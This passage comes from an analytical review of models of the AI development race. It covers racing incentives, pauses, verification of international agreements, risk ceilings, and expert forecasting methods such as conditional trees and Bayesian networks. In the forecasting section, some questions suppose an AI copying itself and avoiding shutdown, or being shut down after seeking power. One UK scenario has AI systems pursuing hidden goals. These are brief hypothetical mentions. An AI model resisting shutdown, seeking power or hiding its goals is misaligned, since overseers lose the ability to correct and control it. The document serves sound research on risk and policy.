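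Gan concludes that the Accord wouldn't slow the race. Companies could still choose any research share, and finishing early would still improve their chance of winning the prize. The Accord's audits might lead to more safety work, so Gan also calculates what would happen if every company put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which by the arrival formula would shorten the takeoff period to about 16 months. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 4%.

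In this calculation, a company with 25% of its compute in safety and 75% in research has none left for customers. Companies in the model accept this because their payoff includes no income from customers during the takeoff period. Real companies need that income to pay for chips, so they would probably respond to a higher safety share with a much smaller increase in research.

The conclusion that the Accord leaves the pace unchanged also follows almost directly from how the model represents the Accord. It is treated as a policy that changes neither the permitted research shares nor the payoffs, so it can't change the outcome. The audits could still matter in practice if an auditor's objections delayed training runs, or if customers preferred companies with good audits. Either would change something that Gan holds fixed. The model is more useful for showing that the Accord can slow development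 only by limiting speed or making it less rewarding.

### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months are an input, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed research share of 50%. Refitting the contest to a share of 25% would have given a racing period of 22 months, and refitting it to 75% would have given about 16 months.

The research share has some connection to real data. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the calibration. But nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a company's chance of commercial leadership, and the results are sensitive to this effect. If it were half as strong as the fitted value, companies would put 8% of their compute into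 research and take 29 months to finish. If it were twice as strong, they would put all their compute except the safety share into research and finish in under 15 months.

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% risk at full speed instead of the AI Futures Project's 75%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If the risk were below about 12%, companies would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest, so the contest could no longer explain the assumed share. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, and assuming one would probably raise the estimates, but someone who accepts numbers that low has little reason to attribute the fast pace to competition for the prize.

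Gan assumes that the AI Futures Project's 40% risk under government caps results from a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with no compute growth during the pause. This assumption determines how much a year of safety research is worth, and therefore how much anyone gains from delay.

The results for the common rule depend heavily on continued growth in compute. Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06% of the final stock is more than the whole initial stock. Companies would have to keep expanding their compute at today's rate for almost six years while using almost none of it to improve capability. Income from customers might justify that, but the model doesn't include that test. A planner like the one in GATE would reconsider its investment as soon as it learned of the rule. If companies bought fewer chips, the same progress with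 the same research share would take longer than 69 months.

### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

A pledge to slow down would fail in Gan's model because each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't speed up if a rival breaks the pledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time and find that self-interest can sometimes sustain restraint.

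In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the level of danger that racing would bring, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single hazard rate:

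| Hazard from racing | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Keeping pace with safety |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which makes the limits 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard from racing is 0.9, between the two limits, so either outcome is possible. If the leading company slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then matches its pace, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do.

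For hazards in the middle range, this model has two correct answers for how fast companies would go, even when every parameter is known. A public commitment could move companies from racing to restraint by changing what they expect of each other, without any change in profits or penalties, but it could also fail to do so. Gan's approach gives a single answer partly because it leaves out such reactions, so its conclusion about voluntary pledges deserves less confidence than its comparison of a race with a binding rule. However, Fudenberg and Koh don't fit their model to real companies, so we can't use it to determine which row of the table describes the industry.

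### Where the race models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies see each other's progress only after a delay, a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the hazard stays limited however far companies run ahead of safety, restraint survives only when the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that the race is safest when nobody knows anything. In their model, teams choose once and never react, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and watch each other closely, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion. In a final sprint too short for anyone to respond, Armstrong and colleagues' model might be the better guide.

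Better safety research also has opposite effects on speed in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes companies more willing to hold back, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth. In Gan's, making safety research 25% more productive leads racing companies to raise their research share from 50% to 61%, because a delay would then remove less danger. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the companies had not sped up. The effects differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can avoid all risk by staying below a threshold, whereas Gan's can only reduce it. A government that wanted to slow development by funding safety research would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

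Adding competitors usually increases the risk. In Gan's calibration, two companies would take about 28 months and four would take 15, if each brings its own compute and the danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies might slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that didn't need to cut corners.

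*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more companies. Each company then puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number. Predicting how cheaper chips would affect the risk therefore requires an assumption about the number of competitors.

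In Gan's model, companies don't pay for compute, so changing the price of chips has no effect. According to Gan, developers in the model from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's 2023 working paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, so that model can be used to study compute prices and safety subsidies. It is a better starting point than Gan's for asking how a tax on chips would affect spending on safety, but Gan's is better for asking how many months a limit on research would add.

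## How are pauses and agreements modelled?

"A one-year pause in AI development" is too vague a scenario for any model to run. The user also has to specify what stops, whether safety research continues, whether companies keep adding chips, which countries take part and how development restarts. These choices can affect the result more than the length of the pause does.

### The choices that define a pause

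*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the size of training runs and banning research that advances towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's AI. The research ban matters because a cap on training runs alone would not stop algorithms from improving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the largest legal training run would have 27 times as much effective compute after three years. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a stricter pause, in which all capability research stops.

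*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the takeoff model from the last section to show how much safety research matters. The table covers a 12-month pause that begins when the Automated Coder arrives. After the pause, development follows its original course a year late.

| Use of compute during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All of it serves customers | about 57% |
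| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the half that capability research was using | 15% |

The 57% comes from putting Gan's values into the paper's formula. It is below 75% because Gan assumes that companies keep learning about safety from models they have already deployed. The 40% is an input to the model, not a finding.

These figures also assume that development resumes at its old pace. But if compute doubles every six months during the pause, companies have four times as much after a year. If they again put half of it into research, they complete the takeoff period in 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays its end by only five months. After a three-year pause, the takeoff period takes less than four months, and after a five-year pause, about one.

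The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns of a very fast takeoff once an international agreement collapses. In Gan's model, however, a fast restart reduces risk because dangerous models are in use for less time. A 12-month pause at the start would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything about safety. Gan acknowledges that fast training may be more dangerous than the model assumes, in which case a pause could backfire. The user chooses how danger depends on speed, so the model can't provide evidence about whether a fast restart raises or lowers risk.

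*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, whose AI is six months behind and whose safety research is half as productive. The results depend heavily on when the danger ends.

| Scenario | Catastrophe, if danger ends when the first country finishes | Catastrophe, if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

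The first column covers the case where the country that finishes first can protect everyone from the other's AI. In that case, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly less than when the leader pauses alone. Including the rival helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months falls behind.

### How quickly a rival catches up

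The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The Project argues that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American algorithms and to training on the outputs of American models. If American companies halted, Chinese companies would soon have less to learn from them, so the Project estimates that catching up would take about a year.

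*Agreements Have a Clock* turns this argument into an equation:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after T months:

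T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress at first. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest, because diffusion slows as there is less left to learn from the leader.

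In Gan's full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, the initial share is 81%. Nobody has measured this share, so Gan infers it from the Project's two estimates. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of about 94%, and an eight-month lead about 58%.

The model can also show how to gain time. The follower would need 14.9 months to catch up if better security at American companies halved diffusion, and 13.5 months if export controls on chips slowed its own research by a quarter.

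A leader that slows down without halting must keep about 0.85% of its compute in research to stay ahead. The common rule in the last section keeps only 0.06% in research, which would let a foreign rival overtake the leader after about 14 months. The 69-month takeoff period under that rule therefore requires the rival to slow down too.

### How long an agreement can last

Once two countries have agreed to pause, each has a reason to advance in secret. In Gan's worked example, a pause that both countries observe is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats and leaves the other with 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both race.

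Suppose inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and a response comes too late after w months. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−m × w), so cheating doesn't pay if:

e^(−m × w) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Each country loses 27 × m to monitoring and won't accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response window, w, is at least 6.9 months.

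At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which leaves plenty of time to respond. But its chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. After month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

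| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before it ended. For a longer pause with monitoring at half the price, the same equations give a limit of about 37 months. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that near-term research and policy can reduce the cost of verification. A limit on chips would address the cause more directly, because the response window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

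The standard of deterrence here is low, because at the start, enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. To keep the rival's chance of cheating successfully below 10%, a government would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. These payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, whereas the simulations give 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated risks, a race would at first be so deadly that the leader would keep waiting rather than restart, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Cooperation could be sustained only between month 6.1, when safety research would have made a race less deadly, and month 10.4.

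The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader for a time, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to fear such cheating.

The follower in the calibration is also very weak, with its own research as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the United States' compute advantage at tenfold, which would give China 10%. If China used its compute as efficiently as the leader and stayed six months behind, Gan's sensitivity tests imply that cooperation would stop being supportable between months 2.5 and 8.

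### Slowing down while a rival races

In Gan's model, a country that slows its own companies without an agreement can make the world less safe. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no follower, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% if the follower is racing. A rule that makes companies use older AI models for research lowers the risk to 68% without a follower, but raises it to 87% with one.

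Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when its models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, so the world faces two highly dangerous AI programmes for longer. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period work better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety throughout, the global probability falls to 41%.

This result holds only if the follower races regardless of what the leader does and all danger ends when the first country finishes. The second assumption makes finishing quickly look safe. If danger lasts until both countries finish, the risk is 99% with the race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older-model rule, so neither rule increases the risk.

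The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. But it accepts that slowing down earlier may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy a company's models. It also argues that racing with weak security could give China superhuman AI soon after American companies build it. Less drastic rules would affect the race with China much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would shift it by perhaps 1 to 2%.

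### Risk ceilings and development deadlines

A government may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that a rival won't overtake it. Gan models the first promise as a risk ceiling of about 5% a month across the industry, and the second as a development deadline, under which no capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Without any safety research, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research. The total is 17.2 months, which is 57% of the 30 months that the deadline allows. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

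Even if safety research is more than 57% as productive as assumed, the promises may still fail, because companies need compute to develop AI. Gan proposes putting all compute into safety research for a year and then repeating the original 18-month development path. Because compute has quadrupled, repeating the path takes only an eighth of it, and the rest stays in safety research. Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at 69% the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

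Customers receive nothing for all 30 months. Over five years they lose 13% of the value of AI services, but this probably understates the loss, because compute keeps doubling in the model even though companies have no sales to pay for it. If a government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research, in which customers would lose 4.1%.

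If safety research proves less productive than expected, a ceiling limits the danger but lengthens the delay. In the simulations, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. With fixed shares of compute for research and safety, the delay stays at 12 months but the danger varies. If safety research achieved nothing, fixing the shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer.

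All of this assumes that safety knowledge from early models also protects people from later ones. If half of it became obsolete as capability rose, a year of initial safety research wouldn't be enough even at the assumed productivity. Nick Bostrom argues that a later pause can be worth more because stronger AI may make safety research more productive. Gan tests a case in which that productivity triples and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from month 0 to month 9.2, but waiting lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

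### One worked example behind three models

Gan's three models, which cover racing companies, agreements and risk ceilings, share most of their equations and take their main targets from *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals in that post and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". If all three models show large benefits from early safety research, that is mostly because they share one assumption about how productive such research is.

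In one alternative Gan tests, the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed. Cooperation is then supportable until month 19.1 instead of 18.9, but a three-year pause by both countries leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe instead of 2%. The length of the takeoff period therefore affects the benefit of pausing more than it affects the shrinking response window.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies uses none of these numbers, but it also shows that restraint can collapse if rivals see each other's progress too late. This supports Gan's general point about detection, but not any particular date. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), whom Gan cites, assume it is uncertain how dangerous a technology is, and find that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

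### Plan A

The most detailed scenario of an agreement is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

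*Agreements Have a Clock* summarises the verification terms. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research is open. The Project also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's newest computers would be within the other's reach, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing them.

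A five-year pause is much longer than any period of cooperation in Gan's example, including the 37 months with cheaper monitoring. But the comparison is rough, because Plan A pauses at a higher capability level and a country that cheated would probably have to use hidden chips, not its whole declared stock. The main uncertainty is therefore how much compute a country could hide. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

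The scenario also assumes political agreement. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that the scenario requires American leaders to accept by 2028 that they are in a race with China to superintelligence. The reader also thought the government might take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

### Why an agreement might fail or cost too much

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the ability to detect violations doesn't explain why a country would keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Gan's example doesn't address this objection because it holds each country's payoffs fixed. Friedman adds that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many of the necessary verification systems don't yet exist.

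Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, think this is why arms control is so rare. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include this exposure, so the true cost could be well above the level at which cooperation becomes impossible.

War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes how American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how many inspections a nuclear test ban would require. Both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would cap large training runs but leave out algorithmic research, which is harder to inspect, so effective compute would keep growing.

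According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Plan A predicts that a permanent pause would collapse within years or decades, possibly restarting the race in worse political conditions. The risk that someone secretly develops superintelligence also grows as the pause continues.

A pause also postpones the benefits of AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten worries about losing innovations that could help with falling fertility and productivity. In Gan's example, pausing costs each country 0.2 and active development costs 0.8, so a pause saves resources. If postponed benefits raised the cost of pausing to 0.45, neither country would fund enough monitoring, even at the start. A pause would postpone fewer benefits if existing AI still produced rapid growth. Plan A's economic model, as a reader quotes it, has average wealth rising about 200-fold in the 2030s.

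Some organisations would rather widen the American lead. Anthropic argues that democracies should protect their advantage in compute and avoid helping China catch up. IFP, a think tank, recommends extending the lead to gain time while developing verification technology. In Gan's model, a wider lead gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But if the leader also expected to hold 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement could be supported only until month 10.8.

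## What can expert judgement add?

No government has paused frontier AI development, so nobody can estimate the effect of a pause from past cases. A structured panel can still ask several experts the same question about a pause and record their answers as probabilities. It can also ask about conditions that none of the models include, such as a public backlash after an AI accident.

### Checking that the answers fit together

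Suppose an expert gives AI a 40% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a pause before then, and that the milestone would have a 20% chance if the pause happened. These answers determine a fourth:

chance without a pause = (40% − 25% × 20%) / 75% = about 47%

If she says that the chance without a pause is 40%, she has contradicted herself, because her answers then imply an overall chance of 35% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40%). The organiser can show her the conflict and ask which number she wants to change.

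People often make the cruder mistake of giving probabilities that contradict each other. An expert who gives a pause a 60% chance, and the milestone an 80% chance if there is a pause, can't consistently put the milestone's overall chance below 48%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built a check for this into a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and report in *Conditional Trees* that forecasters often failed it at first. Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate. In the earlier example, a 70% chance with a pause and 30% without would be just as consistent as 20% and 47%.

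### Finding the questions that matter

The FRI team wanted to know which future events would most change people's minds about a long-term outcome. They chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the outcome, so their results are about danger rather than the pace of progress. The same method would work for a question about pace.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events with at least a 10% chance that would raise that probability a lot. They usually did this for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, to produce a chain of events called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

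Eight superforecasters then gave quick judgements on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The most promising questions went into a longer survey, along with a few others for comparison. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in this survey, and 11 experts answered three or six questions each.

The team scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability p, they measured uncertainty by its entropy:

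H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. The score compares the entropy before the answer is known with the average entropy afterwards. In the pause example, the entropy starts at 0.673. It would fall to 0.500 if the expert learned that there would be a pause and rise to 0.691 if she learned that there wouldn't. The weighted average of these two values is 0.643, so learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty about the milestone by about 4% on average.

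| Event | Score among superforecasters | Score among experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
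| AI investment is high in 2070 but safety work and political attention lag behind | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI in 2070 is both highly capable and aligned (acting as its developers intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average than popular AI questions from forecasting websites. A website question about restrictions on compute, which resolves after 2030, scored only 0.13%. The ranking within the table is much less reliable, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The second row ranks high among superforecasters largely because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

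The forecasts also changed between surveys. Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events, and two of them roughly quadrupled their overall probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues think either recent events or the exercise itself may have caused this. If the exercise did, some people's first answers didn't reflect everything they already believed.

A high score doesn't identify a good policy either. The score depends partly on how likely an event is, which is useful for deciding what to monitor. But suppose the pause had only a 1% chance of happening, and the milestone still had a 20% chance with the pause and about a 40% chance without it. The pause's score would fall to roughly 0.1%, even though it would halve the chance of the milestone, which is what should matter to a minister with the power to impose it.

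### Disagreement that evidence may not settle soon

The answers depend heavily on who is on the panel. Most of the experts the FRI team interviewed put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the superforecasters in its surveys averaged 0.25%. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought similar groups together for eight weeks in 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Each group had 11 people, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

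At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their forecasts gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Often-debated questions about progress in many other capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects would narrow it even less.

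The two groups agreed on much about the technology. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. A government could therefore get similar scenarios for AI capability from both groups but very different scenarios for its consequences. Averaging the final medians would give a risk of about 10%, which matches neither group's view. Publishing a separate set of conditional forecasts for each group would be more informative.

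### Combining judgements about a chain of events

Experts usually find it easier to judge one step at a time than a whole scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of combining such judgements. One is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point to each event from the events that affect its probability. Experts estimate the probability of each event for every combination of the events that affect it, and a computer works out what these estimates imply together. A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network.

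In an invented network for the pause, progress in the next few years is either fast or slow. Its speed affects whether governments impose a pause, and both the speed and any pause affect the milestone.

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this speed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of the milestone without a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with a pause | 40% | 10% |

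The overall chance of a pause is 25%. The milestone has a 60% chance if progress is fast, averaging over pause and no pause, and a 20% chance if progress is slow. Fast and slow progress are equally likely, so the milestone's overall chance is 40%. If experts later learn that progress is fast, they can update every other probability without starting again.

To build the network, experts must state which events depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues think published estimates of AI risk often neglect these dependencies, but they warn that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption and hard to check. A Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so to represent AI that speeds up AI research, the modeller would need separate events for each year. The number of probabilities experts must estimate would then grow quickly.

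Experts are often unsure of the probabilities and quantities they estimate, and Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the result. An expert gives a range for each uncertain input instead of a single number. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times.

This also works with the equations from earlier sections. In the earlier case, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 27 months without a slowdown. An expert might think a law would cut horizon growth to 60% of its old rate, but that anything from 30% to 90% is possible. The best guess alone gives a delay of 18 months. With a triangular distribution, which makes values near the best guess the most likely, the average delay is about 20 months and the middle 80% of results run from 8 to 35 months. The average is higher than the best guess because a rate below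 60% adds more time than a rate equally far above 60% saves. The simulation can't correct a poor range, so if the expert were overconfident, its answer would be misleadingly precise.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) combines expert panels with simulation to estimate harm from cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts first estimate these without AI, then how they would change if attackers had an AI with a given benchmark score. For example, suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The total is $20 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $45 million.

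Murray and colleagues get their estimates using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise. They also try language models as estimators, because few people know both AI and a particular kind of risk well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human and language-model panels and puts the attack scenarios into a Bayesian network. These methods suit attacks with clear steps. Murray and colleagues don't claim that theirs works for effects that build up gradually across society, such as disruption to jobs.

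### A conditional probability can hide a policy's effect

In the pause network, a pause halves the chance of the milestone whether progress is fast or slow. Yet an expert who believed every number in the network would give the milestone the same 40% chance with or without a pause. Pauses happen only when progress is fast, and the chance is then 40%. When there is no pause, progress is fast in one case out of three. The chance is 80% in the fast cases and 20% in the slow ones, which also averages to 40%.

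The usual question, "What is the chance of the milestone if there is a pause?", therefore makes the pause look useless. The pause would also score zero as a question in a conditional tree, because knowing whether it happens would not change the expert's forecast of the milestone.

To estimate the effect of a pause, the analyst has to treat it as imposed rather than observed, as in the coffee example. This means ignoring the row for the chance of a pause and keeping the 50% chance of each speed. The milestone then has a 25% chance with an imposed pause and 50% without one.

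Similarly, superforecasters in the FRI survey lowered their estimate of extinction risk by a fifth on average when told to assume that no AI in 2070 would be both highly capable and aligned. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this to mean there would probably be no highly capable AI at all. The result doesn't show that preventing aligned AI would make people safer. The team had not required the links in its trees to be causal.

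Conditional markets have the same problem. Traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if AI reaches the milestone, with all trades refunded if there is no pause. A second contract would cover the case without a pause. Traders who agreed with the network would price both at 40 cents. Traders can profit by accurately predicting how likely the milestone is when there is a pause, but that probability includes any effect of the conditions that led to the pause.

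Better questions can reduce the problem. An organiser could ask for the effect of a pause separately under fast and slow progress, then weight the answers by the overall chance of each. This works only if the experts have thought of everything that affects both the pause and the milestone. The organiser could also specify the cause of the pause, such as a court order made for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. In principle, a government could make a market's prices reflect the effect of a policy by promising to decide at random whether to adopt it, but a government seems unlikely to decide on an AI pause that way.

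### Scenarios without probabilities

Some panels describe several futures without estimating how likely each one is. The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which differ in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five for the British government, which combine different speeds of progress with different social and political outcomes.

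| UK scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit its use, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and many new jobs appear |
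| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI displaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race ahead, and AI systems pursue hidden goals |

The office built the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation.

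Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Slow Burn, for example, gets 1 for capability and 4 for security. These scores rank outcomes within the range the office thought plausible, so a 4 isn't twice as much as a 2. They also give no growth rate for compute, so the scenarios can't show how many months of delay a cap on compute would add. Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, the causes are the limits of compute, data and current AI designs, while in Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A subsidy for better training data might help in Slow Burn but would do little about the chip disruption in Open Frontier.

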